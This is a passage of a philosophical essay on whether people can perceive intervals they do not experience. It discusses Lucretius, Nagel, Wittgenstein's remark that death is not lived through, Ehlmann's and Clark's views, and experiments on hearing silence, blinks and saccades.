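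Lucretius supports this by testing whether people's fears are consistent. If being torn by animals is terrible for a corpse, then burning on a pyre, suffocating in honey, stiffening on cold stone or being crushed under earth should be just as terrible. Yet some of these are ordinary ways of treating the dead. The corpse feels neither the animals nor the pyre, so someone who dreads only the animals is reacting to how each scene looks to an onlooker.

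The mistake Lucretius identified in how people think about their own corpses also explains why they tend to imagine non-experience as a long wait in the dark. A woman asked to imagine being unconscious for ten hours will probably imagine blackness and silence with nothing to do. She has removed the sights and sounds but kept an observer who notices their absence. The hours drag for that observer, as they would for anyone lying awake in a dark room. Imagining a thousand years this way is horrifying because the observer has to endure all of them, whereas an unconscious person experiences none of them.

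A patient who was unconscious for ten hours can later imagine, quite accurately, what the nurse at his bedside saw during that time. He goes wrong only if he imagines that he experienced those hours as she did. Lucretius mocks a similar confusion in drinkers who lament that pleasure is short, as though the worst thing about death would be feeling thirsty.

Lucretius's psychological explanation is a conjecture based on how people talk. The man who hates the thought of vultures may simply care what happens to his body, as he might care what happens to his house. Rosenbaum finds the conjecture very interesting and suggests that people habitually identify themselves with their bodies, citing the custom of burying the dead in sturdy boxes with comfortable bedding. But families may choose the bedding out of respect or for the sake of the mourners.

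Nagel objects to a closely related idea, that people fear death because they have tried and failed to imagine what being dead is like. He agrees that there is nothing to imagine, but the same is true of total unconsciousness. People who dread death don't usually mind being unconscious, provided that it doesn't shorten their waking life by much. If the failure of imagination caused the fear, they should dread both.

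This is a strong reply to the claim that the spectator fully explains the fear of death. It doesn't count against using the spectator to explain how people *picture* non-experience, which they may do badly without fearing it. Nagel remarks that it is easy to imagine oneself unconscious from the outside, which is what Lucretius accuses the man of doing without noticing.

### Sleep and waking

In lines 919–930, Lucretius comes closest to Locke's example. He says that when mind and body are both asleep, nobody misses himself or his life, and the sleep could go on for ever for all the sleeper cares.

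He is writing about desire, but his remark also applies to the perception of time. Suppose two women fall asleep at midnight, and one will wake at eight while the other will never wake. At three in the morning, neither is impatient or has any sense of whether her night will be short or endless. The length of an unexperienced interval makes no difference to its subject while it lasts, even if it is infinite.

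Lucretius then distinguishes sleep from death. A sleeper's atoms have not strayed far from the motions that produce sensation, so he can wake suddenly and collect himself. Death scatters the atoms much more widely, and nobody wakes from it. Lucretius concludes that death must concern us even less than sleep, "if less there can be" than nothing. That qualification also applies to experience, since nobody can have less than none. Although the dead person's atoms are more scattered, he cannot be any further than the sleeper from perceiving the interval.

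Sleep differs from death, however, because the sleeper wakes. She can then work out how long she slept, and she can also have Locke's odd impression that the night had no length. Nobody wakes from death, so the dead can do neither, and death seems neither short nor long to them. People sometimes say that death, however long it lasts, will be over in a flash for the person who has died. They are again imagining Lucretius's spectator, this time at the end of death, finding that it went by quickly.

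The case against perceiving unexperienced intervals therefore cannot rest entirely on facts about death. The difficult question is whether a subject who regains experience could perceive the interval she has just come through, and the dead never regain experience.

### The mirror and the endless future

We live after the time before our birth, so we can look back on it. In lines 972–977 Lucretius tells his readers to look back at the eternity before they were born and see that it was nothing to them. Nature, he says, holds it up as a mirror of the time after death. Warren explains the image by the ancient habit of thinking that people face the past, which they can see, and back into the future, which they can't. A mirror in front of a man shows him what is behind his back, so by looking at the time before his birth he sees what is coming.

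Looking back at the time before our birth gives us no impression of its length. Suppose a woman grows up believing that the world is six thousand years old and learns at twenty that it is billions of years old. She has to revise her beliefs about history, but she doesn't come to feel that she waited longer to be born, because the two histories are the same in her own experience.

Lucretius's mirror illustrates the claim better than it proves it, because looking back can also fail to reveal times that were full of experience. Hardly anyone remembers being six months old, although babies are presumably awake for much of the day and have experiences. A person who looks back and finds nothing can't tell from that alone where non-existence stopped and forgotten experience began. Watts raised the same problem for Locke with his example of a man who loses a month.

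Nagel thinks the mirror is misleading for another reason. If a man had not died when he did, he would have lived longer, but he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Nagel concludes that death deprives the man of life in a way that a late birth does not. Rosenbaum finds no such asymmetry, and in a footnote to a longer version of his own essay, Nagel admits that his answer troubles him and that Lucretius's argument may still need a reply. Nagel and Rosenbaum disagree about what a person loses, but neither thinks that we perceive one of these stretches of time and not the other.

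At the end of the book (lines 1087–1094), Lucretius says that living longer takes nothing away from the time we will spend dead. A man who dies today will be out of existence for no less time than one who died months or years ago.

If death lasts forever, the arithmetic supports Lucretius, because subtracting eighty years, or eighty thousand, from an endless future still leaves an endless future. But his point about perception holds even if time is finite. If the universe, and time with it, ended next year, someone who died in Homer's day would have been dead far longer than someone who died this morning, but neither would have experienced any of that time.

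Nagel gives an example that doesn't involve infinity. Even if death is an evil, he says, Shakespeare has not so far had more of it than Proust. Shakespeare died in 1616 and Proust in 1922, so Shakespeare has been dead for 306 years longer, but he has no point of view from which those extra years have passed.

### Can a loss be bad if nobody experiences it?

Nagel agrees with much of this but rejects Epicurus's conclusion. He thinks death can be a great evil for the person who dies, and he argues for this by attacking the claim about value.

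Nagel begins with misfortunes that their victims never feel, such as that of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. If only what a person experiences can be bad for him, then none of this is bad for the man unless he suffers as a result, which Nagel finds hard to believe. He adds that we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it would be strange to say betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes us unhappy.

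Nagel's main example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. His carer satisfies all the desires he has left. The man doesn't mind his condition, and if we look only at how he feels now, nothing is wrong. To see the misfortune, we have to compare him with the person he was and the person he could have been. Nagel likewise argues that death is bad because of the life it takes away, not because of anything in the state of being dead.

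Rosenbaum answers that Epicurus needs just the weaker claim that a thing is bad for someone only if he *can* experience it at some time, even if he never does. The betrayed man doesn't know about the betrayal but could find out, whereas a dead man couldn't. Rosenbaum compares the dead man to a man who has always been deaf, for whom a dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony is not bad at all. He also thinks that death is unlike ordinary losses, because a man whose creditors take his business still exists afterwards without it, while a dead man no longer exists.

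Rosenbaum's reply deals with the betrayal as Nagel describes it, but it has trouble with a version in which the friends die with their secret and the man has no way of learning it. Rosenbaum would then have to say that the betrayal was harmless unless it affected the man in some other way, and most people will not think it less of a betrayal because it was well hidden. The example of the deaf man doesn't help much either, because the only bad thing about the performance is how it sounds. The injured adult is an even harder case. Rosenbaum could say that the injury affects the adult, who therefore experiences it, if only in the weak sense in which people experience radiation. But Epicurus tied good and evil to awareness, so a premise that counts unnoticed effects as experience is very different from his.

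Nagel seems to have the stronger argument. According to *Death is Nothing! A Defense of Epicureanism* (2020), a dissertation that defends Epicurus, few philosophers of death find the Epicurean argument convincing.

None of this weakens the claim about experience, and Nagel's account relies on it. He accepts that being dead has no unpleasant features of its own, so he looks for the badness of death in what it takes away. He also says that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling at once into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. Those twenty years would be worthless to the patient because he would experience nothing in them.

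For an ordinary sleeper, too, whether an unexperienced interval can harm her is a separate question from whether she can perceive it. Suppose a woman sleeps through the hour in which her dying brother calls to say goodbye. Nagel would say that she has lost something even if she never learns of the call, and Epicurus would say that nothing bad happens to her until missing the call causes her pain. But if she does learn of it, it will be from a phone message or her family, and neither philosopher would say that she perceived the hour she slept through.

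## What did Wittgenstein mean by "death is not an event in life"?

Epicurus and Lucretius wrote mostly about the time after death, while the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote about the point at which experience stops. His best-known remark on it comes near the end of *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), a book of short numbered remarks, many of which comment on earlier ones. In C. K. Ogden's edition, remark 6.4311 begins: "Death is not an event of life. Death is not lived through."

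The more familiar "event in life" comes from a later translation by David Pears and Brian McGuinness, who render the second sentence as "we do not live to experience death". Both translations can mislead. People who live through a war survive it, so Ogden's "lived through" could mean merely that nobody survives death. The later version sounds as if we die too soon to experience death, as a man might die too soon to see his grandchildren. The Wittgenstein Initiative's *Marjorie Perloff 1931-2024* prints the German, "Den Tod erlebt man nicht", beside Ogden's English. *Erleben* is an ordinary verb for experiencing something, so a plain translation would be "one does not experience death".

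Just before this, in 6.43, Wittgenstein says that good or bad will can change only the limits of the world, not the facts, and that a happy person's world is different as a whole from an unhappy person's. He adds in 6.431 that in death, too, the world does not change but ceases. In the rest of 6.4311 he distinguishes endless time from timelessness. If eternity means timelessness, then "he lives eternally who lives in the present", and our life is endless in the way that our visual field has no limit. In 6.4312 he says that nothing guarantees the soul survives for ever, and that its survival would solve nothing, because an everlasting life would be as puzzling as this one.

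So Wittgenstein is not claiming that life goes on for ever. He compares it to the visual field, which isn't infinitely large.

### The eye and the field of sight

The comparison goes back to 5.633, where Wittgenstein asks where in the world anyone could find the "metaphysical subject", the self whose world it is. He imagines writing a book called *The World as I Found It*, in which he could describe his body and everything else he came across, but could never mention the self that found them.

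Wittgenstein says that you do not really see the eye, and that nothing in the field of sight lets you conclude that an eye is seeing it. This is his answer to the suggestion that this self is related to the world as the eye is to what it sees. A mirror would show you an eye, but only as one more thing in the field. In 5.634 he connects this with the claim that everything we see could have been otherwise. If the field had to contain the eye, one thing in it could not have been otherwise.

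Remark 5.6331 includes a drawing of the form that the visual field does not have. Scholars have usually discussed it as a picture of an eye inside its own field. Bazzocchi (2014), in *A Significant ‘False Perception’ of Wittgenstein’s Draft on Mind’s Eye*, argues that they have the wrong picture, and that Wittgenstein was criticising the ordinary way of representing the visual field. *Solipsism and the Graspability of Fact* argues that the eye's position matters little, because anyone who draws a field with a boundary is looking at the field and its boundary from outside. On either account, the field has no outline for the person whose field it is.

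Suppose a woman looks straight ahead and moves a finger slowly from her nose towards her ear. At some point she stops seeing it, but she doesn't see it cross a line into an unseen region. If she repeats this on the other side, she can work out how wide her visual field is, but she never sees its limits. By contrast, she can see the edge of a window because she sees both the view inside the frame and the wall around it.

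A horse, with eyes on the sides of its head, sees much further round than a person does, but presumably it sees no border to its visual field either. We therefore can't infer the size of a visual field from the lack of a visible border. Similarly, neither a man who dies at twenty nor a man who dies at ninety experiences a border between life and death, yet both lives end, and one is much longer than the other.

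### Metaphysics, language or ethics?

Commentators often compare 6.4311 with Epicurus's claim that we and death are never present together. In *Wittgenstein and Epicurus*, Kurek aims to show that the two philosophers' views converge. Ireneusz Ziemiński disagrees in an article, the opening of which appears in Man Without Qualities' *Wittgenstein on death* (2013). The dispute is about why Wittgenstein thinks that nobody experiences death.

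Ziemiński thinks Wittgenstein's reason is metaphysical. The subject is a condition for the world's existence, not a part of it, so its death ends the world, and an event that ends the world cannot take place in it. On this reading, Wittgenstein is a transcendental idealist, someone who believes that the world depends on the subject to whom it appears. Epicurus, by contrast, thought a death was an event in the world like any other, in which a compound of atoms breaks up and the atoms continue to exist.

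The obvious difficulty for the idealist reading is that people die and the world is still here. Arnswald (2026), who shares that reading, replies in *Death is not an event in life. Death is not lived through* that other people's deaths are facts in the world, and that the dead person's own world ceases. But "her world has ceased" may then mean only that she no longer experiences anything, which Epicurus would have accepted. *Solipsism and the Graspability of Fact* also rejects the idealist reading. Wittgenstein says in 5.64 that the self shrinks to a point without extension and reality remains. The paper takes this to mean that the self has no content of its own, so it cannot explain what the world is like.

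Wittgenstein may instead be pointing out how the words "experience" and "death" work. Arnswald cites remark 4.024, where Wittgenstein says that we understand a sentence if we know what is the case when it is true. We know this for "my neighbour is dead", but not for "I am experiencing my own death". Suppose a man's heart stops and he later describes travelling down a tunnel towards a light. We might say that he nearly died or, if we are believers, that he briefly visited the next world, but we wouldn't say that he had experienced the end of all his experience.

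Epicurus's argument relied on a theory about atoms and sensation that could have turned out to be false. The point about language is safer, but neither it nor Tractatus 6.4312 settles whether anything comes after death. William Bruening, whom Man Without Qualities also quotes, adds that Wittgenstein's difficulty in understanding talk of immortality doesn't mean he thought it was nonsense.

A third reading takes the remark as advice about how to live. Wittgenstein wrote to Ludwig von Ficker that the point of the *Tractatus* was ethical. Arnswald quotes this letter and a July 1916 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein calls fear in the face of death the best sign of a bad life. On this reading, someone who treats death as a future experience to prepare for is failing to live in the present. Epicurus also wanted to cure the fear of death, but he considered it a mistake that argument could correct,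 while Wittgenstein saw it as a symptom of living badly. Wittgenstein also kept more of religion than Epicurus did. *Apocalypse Now*, a paper on his early remarks about immortality, argues that God and immortality have a place in his preferred solution to the problem of life, although he rejects endless survival as a solution.

The ethical reading best explains why the remark appears among others about will and happiness, and the metaphysical reading best explains why Wittgenstein returns to the visual field. He may well have meant both. But a reader can use the comparison with the visual field without accepting idealism or the ethics, because it requires only that a person cannot see both sides of a limit to her own experience.

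### The two edges of an unexperienced interval

Wittgenstein does not apply the comparison to sleep, but it can be extended that way. An unexperienced interval within a life has two edges, one where experience stops and one where it starts again. To experience either as an edge, the subject would need experience on both sides of it, just as someone who sees the edge of a window sees both the view through it and the wall around it. At the first edge she has experience only before, and at the second only after, so she experiences neither as an edge. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in his preface, where he says that nobody could draw a limit to thought without also thinking what lies beyond it.

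A sleeper, unlike a dead person, has experience on both sides of the interval, and a critic could object on that basis. In the morning she may remember what she was thinking about at midnight and call it her last thought before sleep. But she is then comparing an experience of a dark ceiling with one of a light ceiling. She may notice that the ceiling has changed, but she cannot tell from either experience where her awareness stopped or started.

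The first edge also supports an argument that doesn't depend on the premise about both sides. Suppose a patient counts backwards from 100 as the anaesthetic takes effect. She says "92" and loses consciousness. If the anaesthetist had stopped the drug in time, she would have gone on to say "91". Her experience of saying "92" could have been the same in both cases, so nothing in it can show her that it is the last. Whether an experience is the last depends on what comes after it, just as whether a girl is the youngest child depends on whether her parents have another.

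Perhaps some brains produce a distinctive feeling just before a person loses consciousness. A patient who had learned to recognise it could tell that she was about to go under. But she would be making a prediction while still conscious, and it could turn out false if the anaesthetist kept her awake.

### Falling asleep

People can feel their thoughts wander, the sounds in the room recede, and their book grow heavy as they fall asleep, but they cannot experience the final loss of awareness, so falling asleep is not a counterexample. Suppose we measure a woman's awareness on a scale from 10 to 0, where 0 means no experience at all. She can experience the drop from 3 to 2 because she is aware before and after it, but not the drop from 1 to 0, because at 0 she is aware of nothing.

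There may not even be a last moment for her to miss. Suppose her awareness fades smoothly and reaches zero at exactly midnight. She has some experience at every instant before midnight, but none of those instants is the last, because there is always a later one before midnight. She has a last moment of experience only if experience comes in separate steps.

People who say they caught themselves falling asleep have usually jerked awake and are remembering their awareness fade. Other people don't notice falling asleep. In Scientific American's *A Super-Simple, Non-Quantum Theory of Eternal Consciousness*, a man watching television in bed denies having slept, although his girlfriend heard him snoring. He admits it only when he can't tell her what the dragon did in the last scene and infers from the gap in the plot that he must have slept.

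Arnswald holds that death must be instantaneous rather than gradual. This is doubtful as physiology, since dying often takes a while, but it makes little difference here. Someone who dies slowly has more time to notice that she is fading, but she still doesn't experience the end of it.

The end of sleep is no easier to notice than its beginning. By the time a sleeper thinks "I'm awake", she has already been awake for a moment. She hears the first sound without experiencing it as the first.

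### Does an unperceived end mean no end?

It is tempting to conclude that if a person never experiences the end of her experience, then for her it has no end. This confuses two claims. One is that she is never aware that her experience has stopped. The other is that she is always aware that it is going on. For a woman who dies at midnight, the first is still true at one in the morning, and the second is false. (The first is also true of a stone.)

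In *The Theory of a Natural Eternal Consciousness*, Ehlmann (2020) argues that a person's last conscious moment becomes everlasting from her own perspective. His premises are that people perceive time only by perceiving events, that they are conscious in separate moments of about a twentieth of a second, each of which includes an expectation of the next, and that nobody perceives the passage into a state without experience, such as dreamless sleep. He concludes that the dying person never perceives that her last moment is over. If she believes in that moment that she has arrived in heaven, she will never find out otherwise. Ehlmann calls this a "natural afterlife".

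He calls the everlasting moment an illusion, though one that is real to the dying person. He accepts that, from the standpoint of the living, all awareness has ended, and he does not claim that a dead brain keeps producing experiences.

Ehlmann's premises support the claim that she never learns that the moment has ended. To show that the moment lasts, he also needs the premise that a conscious moment stays present to a person until another one replaces it. He likens conscious moments to the frames of a film. A paused frame stays on the screen because the projector lamp is still shining. Death seems much more like the lamp failing than the film being paused, and when the lamp fails, the screen goes dark even though no other frame has replaced the last one.

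Ehlmann (2022) states the missing premise more openly in a later paper, an addendum to *The Theory of a Natural Eternal Consciousness*. He claims that consciousness pauses in its last moment during dreamless sleep or anaesthesia and resumes from there on waking. His evidence is that people who wake from a vivid dream are often startled to find themselves in bed, as though the dream were still going on. If no next moment ever comes, he argues, the pause never ends. He says brain monitoring could refute him by showing that people retrieve the dream from memory before they feel surprised.

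But the surprise comes after waking, so it is poor evidence of what the sleeper experienced beforehand. Even if she retrieves nothing from memory, her brain may have kept its earlier state and resumed from it. That wouldn't mean she experienced that state all night, just as a bookmark at page 92 doesn't mean someone was reading that page all night.

Ehlmann also says that the last moment before death is cognitively just like the last moment before dreamless sleep. But a sleeper's last thought doesn't seem to her to have lasted eight hours, so by his own comparison there is no reason to expect a dying person's last thought to seem everlasting.

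He challenges his critics to say when the dying person stopped believing that her experience was continuing, and what made her stop. They can answer that she stopped when her brain failed, because it could no longer sustain the belief. She didn't notice this, but people often lose beliefs without noticing, as when they forget an old telephone number.

### Clark and the next experience

Thomas Clark also starts from the idea that we cannot perceive our own end, but he reaches a very different conclusion. In *Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity* (1994), originally a cover article for The Humanist, he attacks the idea that death puts us in a black void. The novelist Anthony Burgess, for example, wrote of the "approaching blackness". Clark objects that there would be no Burgess left to see any blackness, much as Lucretius objected to people imagining themselves standing beside their own corpse.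 He also observes that people experience no gaps in their own lives. For a sleeper, the last vague thought before sleep is followed immediately by the neighbour's dog barking at six in the morning.

Clark then imagines that technicians put him, TC, into suspended animation and alter his memories and character before waking him. If they change only a little, he wakes with a new taste for calf's liver and the impression that he fell asleep a second ago. He goes on to larger and larger changes, until everybody agrees that the man who wakes is not TC. Nobody fell into a void in the mild cases, so Clark sees no reason to think anybody does in the extreme one, where TC's last experience gives way directly to the stranger's first.

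Clark thinks an ordinary death followed by an unrelated birth is much the same, except that no shared body links the two people. He concludes that a dying person should expect more experience rather than nothing, although it will be somebody else's. He doesn't believe in souls, and he admits that no person survives.

Clark is right that nobody experiences a void. But he also needs the premise that if nobody experiences a gap between two experiences, the later one continues the earlier one. An ordinary sleeper who hears the dog can also remember the previous night, and that memory connects the two experiences. The stranger remembers nothing of TC's life. Nobody experiences a gap between TC's last thought and the stranger's first, but only because nobody has both. The premise would also imply that Napoleon's last thought continues in the first experience of every baby born since his death,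 because nobody experiences a gap there either.

Clark partly accepts this, since he says that countless other subjects would do and no particular successor is necessary. But then saying that experience continues after a death means only that other people are having experiences, which nobody denied.

The gradual series of changes doesn't supply the missing premise. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still goes bald, and TC could likewise become a stranger even if it is impossible to say which change makes him one. Clark himself holds that a person is only a fairly stable collection of traits, memories and physical characteristics. If so, the connection between TC and whoever wakes can weaken gradually until none is left.

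Ehlmann and Clark cannot both be right, because Ehlmann's view requires that nothing ever replace the last moment, while Clark holds that another experience follows it at once. Nobody perceives the end of their own experience, but this doesn't favour either view.

Clark extends his view to a universe in which every conscious being dies out and the next one appears millions of years later. He says there would be no subjective interruption. Nobody would perceive those years, but they would still have passed, and if the new beings studied geology, they might be able to date them from the rocks.

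## Are silence and darkness counterexamples?

When an orchestra stops playing, the audience seems to hear the silence, and when the lights fail, people seem to see the dark. The case against perceiving unexperienced intervals relies on the premise that no one can experience a past absence of experience. If people can hear an absence of sound and see an absence of light, a critic may wonder why a mind could not perceive an absence of its own experience.

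### Do people hear silence?

Roy Sorensen thinks that we can hear silence and see darkness. In his view, hearing silence is a success of hearing, which is why a deaf man in a quiet room cannot do it. Similarly, if two cavers are left in the dark when their only lamp goes out, and one has been blind from birth, neither can see the rocks, but only the sighted caver can tell by looking that it is dark.

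Matthew Soteriou, co-author of *Time in the Dream*, tries to explain what we can hear when there is no sound. He proposes that someone who hears a pause between two notes is aware of a stretch of time that other sounds could have filled, much as someone who looks at two chairs can see the empty space between them.

Brian O'Shaughnessy disagreed, calling the experience of silence merely the "cognitive accompaniment of an absence of experience" (quoted in Goh, Phillips and Firestone, *The perception of silence*, 2023). On this view, the listener stops hearing and then judges that it is silent. The view appeals partly because of the thought that we can perceive only what is there. A silence is nothing at all, so it is hard to see how it could affect an ear.

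Neither view gives the critic a counterexample. If O'Shaughnessy is right, a silence is a gap in auditory experience, but the listener only judges that it occurred and does not perceive it. If Sorensen and Soteriou are right, she perceives the silence, so the interval is experienced.

The critic can still learn something from how people detect silence, because a mind might detect its own lapses in the same way.

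### The silence illusions

Goh, Phillips and Firestone looked for evidence in illusions about duration. Hearing divides a stream of sound into separate events, such as the notes of a tune, and these divisions affect how long things seem to last. If silences produce the same illusions as sounds, they reasoned, then hearing treats silences as events too. They ran seven online experiments with 1,000 people, 100 in each of the first six and 400 in the last. Participants listened through headphones to background noise, such as the sound of a busy restaurant or a playground, which sometimes cut out.

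In the first illusion, one long tone seems to last longer than two short tones that take up the same total time. In the silent version, the noise stopped either once or twice, returning briefly between the two silences. Listeners said which whole sequence was longer. When the sequences were equally long, they chose the single silence 66 per cent of the time, the same figure an earlier study had found for tones. They still favoured the single silence when both sequences contained the same amount of silence, which made the sequence with two silences longer. In one such pairing, the single silence lasted 4 seconds and the other sequence lasted 4.5 seconds, including half a second of noise.

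Distraction by the returning noise cannot fully explain the result. In some trials, Goh and colleagues replaced that noise with an equally loud bird chirp, which sounds as though it comes in the middle of one unbroken silence. Listeners held down a key for as long as each sequence had seemed to last, and they held it longer for the silence with the chirp than for the two separate silences.

For the second illusion, listeners heard two tones and compared the time between them with a length they had memorised. The tones seemed further apart when they fell within a silence that interrupted restaurant noise than when there had been no noise. A quarter-second burst of noise beforehand did not produce the same effect.

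The third illusion used two sounds at once, such as an organ and an engine. One of them dropped out four times, for two seconds each time. Then either the same sound dropped out again or, unexpectedly, the other one did. The unexpected silence seemed longer. It had to last only 1,921 milliseconds to seem as long as the earlier silences, while a fifth silence in the same sound had to last 1,986.

That difference of about 66 milliseconds is only 3 per cent. Dividing each *t* value that Goh and colleagues report by the square root of the number of listeners gives a rough standardised effect size. The effect is fairly large (about 0.75) for the first comparison of one silence with two, and small (a little under 0.2) for the unexpected silence.

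Goh and colleagues conclude that people truly hear silence. They also argue that the illusions arise in perception, not in memory. People looking back on a sequence tend to judge it shorter if it contained fewer events, but in these illusions the sequence with fewer silences seemed longer.

This is good evidence against the idea that listeners simply notice that they have stopped hearing and infer that there is no sound. Someone who only inferred this would have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes that people make about tones. But the listeners reported only how long things lasted. The review *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events* argues that the illusions depend on events and not on sound as such. A follower of O'Shaughnessy could agree that the brain divides time into events, some of them soundless, and still deny that anyone hears anything during the soundless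 ones.

*Event-Based Warping* (Goh, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported five further experiments with 500 people. One compared pairs of tones in brief silences with pairs in continuous noise, and again the tones in the silences seemed further apart. Phillips and Firestone also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

Other researchers have found that silence and sound have similar effects in different tasks. In *The sound of silence*, people responded to a target accompanied by an irrelevant tone or silence. People tend to link such distractors with their response, and they linked silence much as they did tones. *Neural Correlates of Dynamic Predictions and Prediction Errors* reports that the brain's early error signals were equally strong for an unexpected silence and an unexpected sound, although some later responses differed. Neither study repeated the illusions,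 but both make it more plausible that hearing registers silence directly.

### A pause and a faint

Two women are at a concert when the orchestra pauses for ten seconds in the middle of a piece. One listens to the pause. The other faints as it begins and regains consciousness as the music starts again. The orchestra is silent for both women, but only the first hears the silence. For the second, the note before the pause leads straight into the note after it.

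The first woman was awake throughout, waiting for the music and feeling her breath and the seat under her. She experienced the absence of sound, while the second woman experienced nothing at all. Likewise, a sighted caver who sleeps dreamlessly after the lamp fails does not see the dark.

The critic could use Goh and colleagues' comparison of a silence to a hole. A hole needs material around it, and a silence of the kind they studied needs sounds before and after it. But the material is there for as long as the hole is, whereas the sounds are gone while the silence lasts. People therefore perceive a stretch of time during which their ears receive nothing. Perhaps the woman who fainted could perceive her ten seconds too, with her experiences before and after them in place of the sounds.

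This overlooks that her neighbour's hearing was still working during the silence. In the experiments, people who had heard a silence of 2.5 seconds could hold down a key for roughly that long. Something in them must have kept track of the time while their ears received no sound. If everything that could keep track had stopped when the noise stopped and restarted when it resumed, silences of one second and five seconds would have left the listener in the same state, with no basis for holding the key longer after the five-second silence.

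James wrote that when thunder breaks a silence, people hear it as breaking the silence rather than as pure thunder, and their feeling of the thunder is also "a feeling of the silence as just gone". That feeling can carry over because they felt the silence before the thunder came. The woman who fainted felt nothing during the interval, so James's example does not show that her first experience afterwards could include it. The last note she heard carries over instead.

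The experiments also used silences that interrupted a particular noise. Goh and colleagues leave open whether anyone can perceive absolute silence, and they doubt that a living person ever encounters it, because blood and breath make sounds. Even the quietest room is therefore unlike an interval in which nothing reaches the mind.

### No entry in the book

Dennett's distinction between getting no information and getting the information that something is missing fits the two women well. Suppose a hotel's guest book has no entry for Tuesday. If the clerk had written "no guests" that day, the book would record that nobody came. Without an entry, a reader can't tell whether nobody came or the clerk was ill and nobody kept the book, and someone who turned the pages without checking the dates wouldn't notice that Tuesday was missing.

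The woman who listened to the pause perceived it as silent, which is something like the clerk writing "no guests". The woman who fainted did not represent the ten seconds at all, so the fact that her mind did not represent them as full does not mean that it represented them as empty.

The same distinction applies to sight. You can't see the area behind your head, but it doesn't look dark to you. Darkness is how a place looks when your eyes are working and little or no light comes from it.

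A century before Dennett, James made a similar point about time. He wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* that consciousness may stop and start again without the person noticing, as under nitrous oxide, in epilepsy or in a faint. The experiences before and after the gap meet, much as the visible surroundings seem to meet across the blind spot. The person's consciousness is unbroken to them, even though a psychologist watching them would find a gap in it. James thought expecting the person to feel the interruption was as pointless as expecting an eye, which cannot hear, to notice a silence.

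James contrasted these unfelt gaps with felt ones, which people know about afterwards, as they usually do on waking from sleep. He was certain that people judge how long they have slept by inferring it from signs they can sense. Felt gaps are therefore no exception to the claim that nobody perceives an unexperienced interval.

His comparison with the eye is slightly unfair, however. An eye can never detect silence because it can never detect sound. But a mind has experiences before and after a gap, so it is less obvious that it could not detect the gap. A fairer comparison would be an eye that sees, stops seeing and then sees again, as happens when someone blinks.

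### What happens to the time of a blink

Adults blink spontaneously 10 to 20 times a minute, according to *The Role of Spontaneous Eye Blinks in Temporal Perception* (Abad-Malo, Alvarado-Cando and Karsilar, 2025). If each blink blocks useful sight for a fifth of a second, someone who blinks 15 times a minute loses three seconds of sight every minute. People seldom notice these interruptions, though they would notice if the lights in the room went off as often and for as long.

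The eye loses its view during both a blink and a power cut, so the loss alone does not determine whether someone notices. Abad-Malo and colleagues describe earlier brain-imaging work in which blinking reduced activity in visual, parietal and prefrontal areas. The researchers linked this reduction to a signal that accompanies the command to blink and prevents people from detecting the change. A power cut comes with no such signal. Abad-Malo and colleagues add that the visual system seems to ignore the gaps left by blinks instead of filling them in.

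If vision skips the gap, anything people see across a blink should seem briefer than it is. In *Where Does Time Go When You Blink?*, Grossman and colleagues (2019) found that 22 people who judged how long a visual stimulus lasted significantly underestimated its duration when they happened to blink during it. The underestimate was related to how long each person's blinks lasted. Blinking made no difference for a second group of 23 people, who judged how long sounds lasted. Grossman and colleagues suggest that the sense of time draws on what each sensory area of the brain is encoding, whether or not the person is aware of it.

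The loss was about 120 milliseconds, and two other studies that compared stimuli with and without blinks found losses of roughly 90 and 117. These people resemble Locke's sleeper, who leaves out the night when he estimates how much time has passed. They see one continuous stimulus, and the missing tenth of a second only makes them judge it to be shorter.

Moving objects give a similar result. In *Perceiving Locations of Moving Objects Across Eyeblinks*, eight people blinked while watching an object move across a screen. The motion looked smoother to them when the object reappeared slightly short of where steady motion would have taken it, so vision may lose some of the time of a blink. But the brain keeps working during the blink. In another experiment, with 16 people, the object stopped during the blink, and people saw its last position as further forward than it really was. Their visual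 systems had apparently continued the motion for a while without any input.

The wider evidence on blinks and time is mixed. Abad-Malo and colleagues analysed existing data from 30 people who classed a white circle as "short" or "long", depending on whether it lasted closer to 200 or 800 milliseconds. A single blink just before the circle appeared cut the odds of a "long" answer by about 40 per cent. Two or more blinks had no significant effect, though only 2.5 per cent of trials had that many. Because the blink ended before the circle appeared, skipped time cannot explain this result.

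Terhune and colleagues had found that a blink during the preceding trial made the next stimulus seem longer, and suggested that changes in dopamine might be responsible. Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues failed to replicate the effects of blinking with complex videos. Blinks probably influence judgements of time in more than one way, and Grossman's result may hold only for simple stimuli. There is much stronger evidence that people fail to notice most of their blinks than there is for any particular effect of blinking on judged duration.

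### The stopped clock

When people glance at a clock, the second hand sometimes seems to stop for longer than a second before ticking normally. The glance involves a saccade, a fast jump of the eyes from one point to another, during which vision is blurred and partly suppressed.

In *Illusory perceptions of space and time preserve cross-saccadic perceptual continuity*, Yarrow, Haggard and colleagues (2001) measured this illusion in 30 people. Participants moved their eyes to a counter on a screen, and the movement triggered the counter to change from "0" to "1". The "1" stayed up for a variable time, and each later digit for one second. Participants said whether they had seen the "1" for more or less time than the later digits.

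After a 22-degree eye movement, which took 72 milliseconds on average, the "1" seemed to last a full second when people had looked at it for only 880 milliseconds. After a 55-degree movement, which took 139 milliseconds, 811 milliseconds were enough. When people kept their eyes still, they had to look at it for about a full second.

Adding the duration of the eye movement to the time spent looking gives almost the same total in both cases (880 + 72 = 952 and 811 + 139 = 950 milliseconds). The remaining 50 milliseconds or so of the second fall before the eyes began to move. Yarrow and colleagues conclude that people experience the digit as having been there since just before the movement, so its perceived duration includes the time when they could not see clearly. A saccade lengthens the perceived duration of a visual stimulus, whereas blinks seem to shorten it.

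In another experiment, the computer sometimes shifted the counter while the eyes were moving. When people noticed the shift, the illusion disappeared. Yarrow and colleagues think that the visual system normally assumes that the object it finds at the end of a saccade was there all along, but drops this assumption when the object has visibly jumped.

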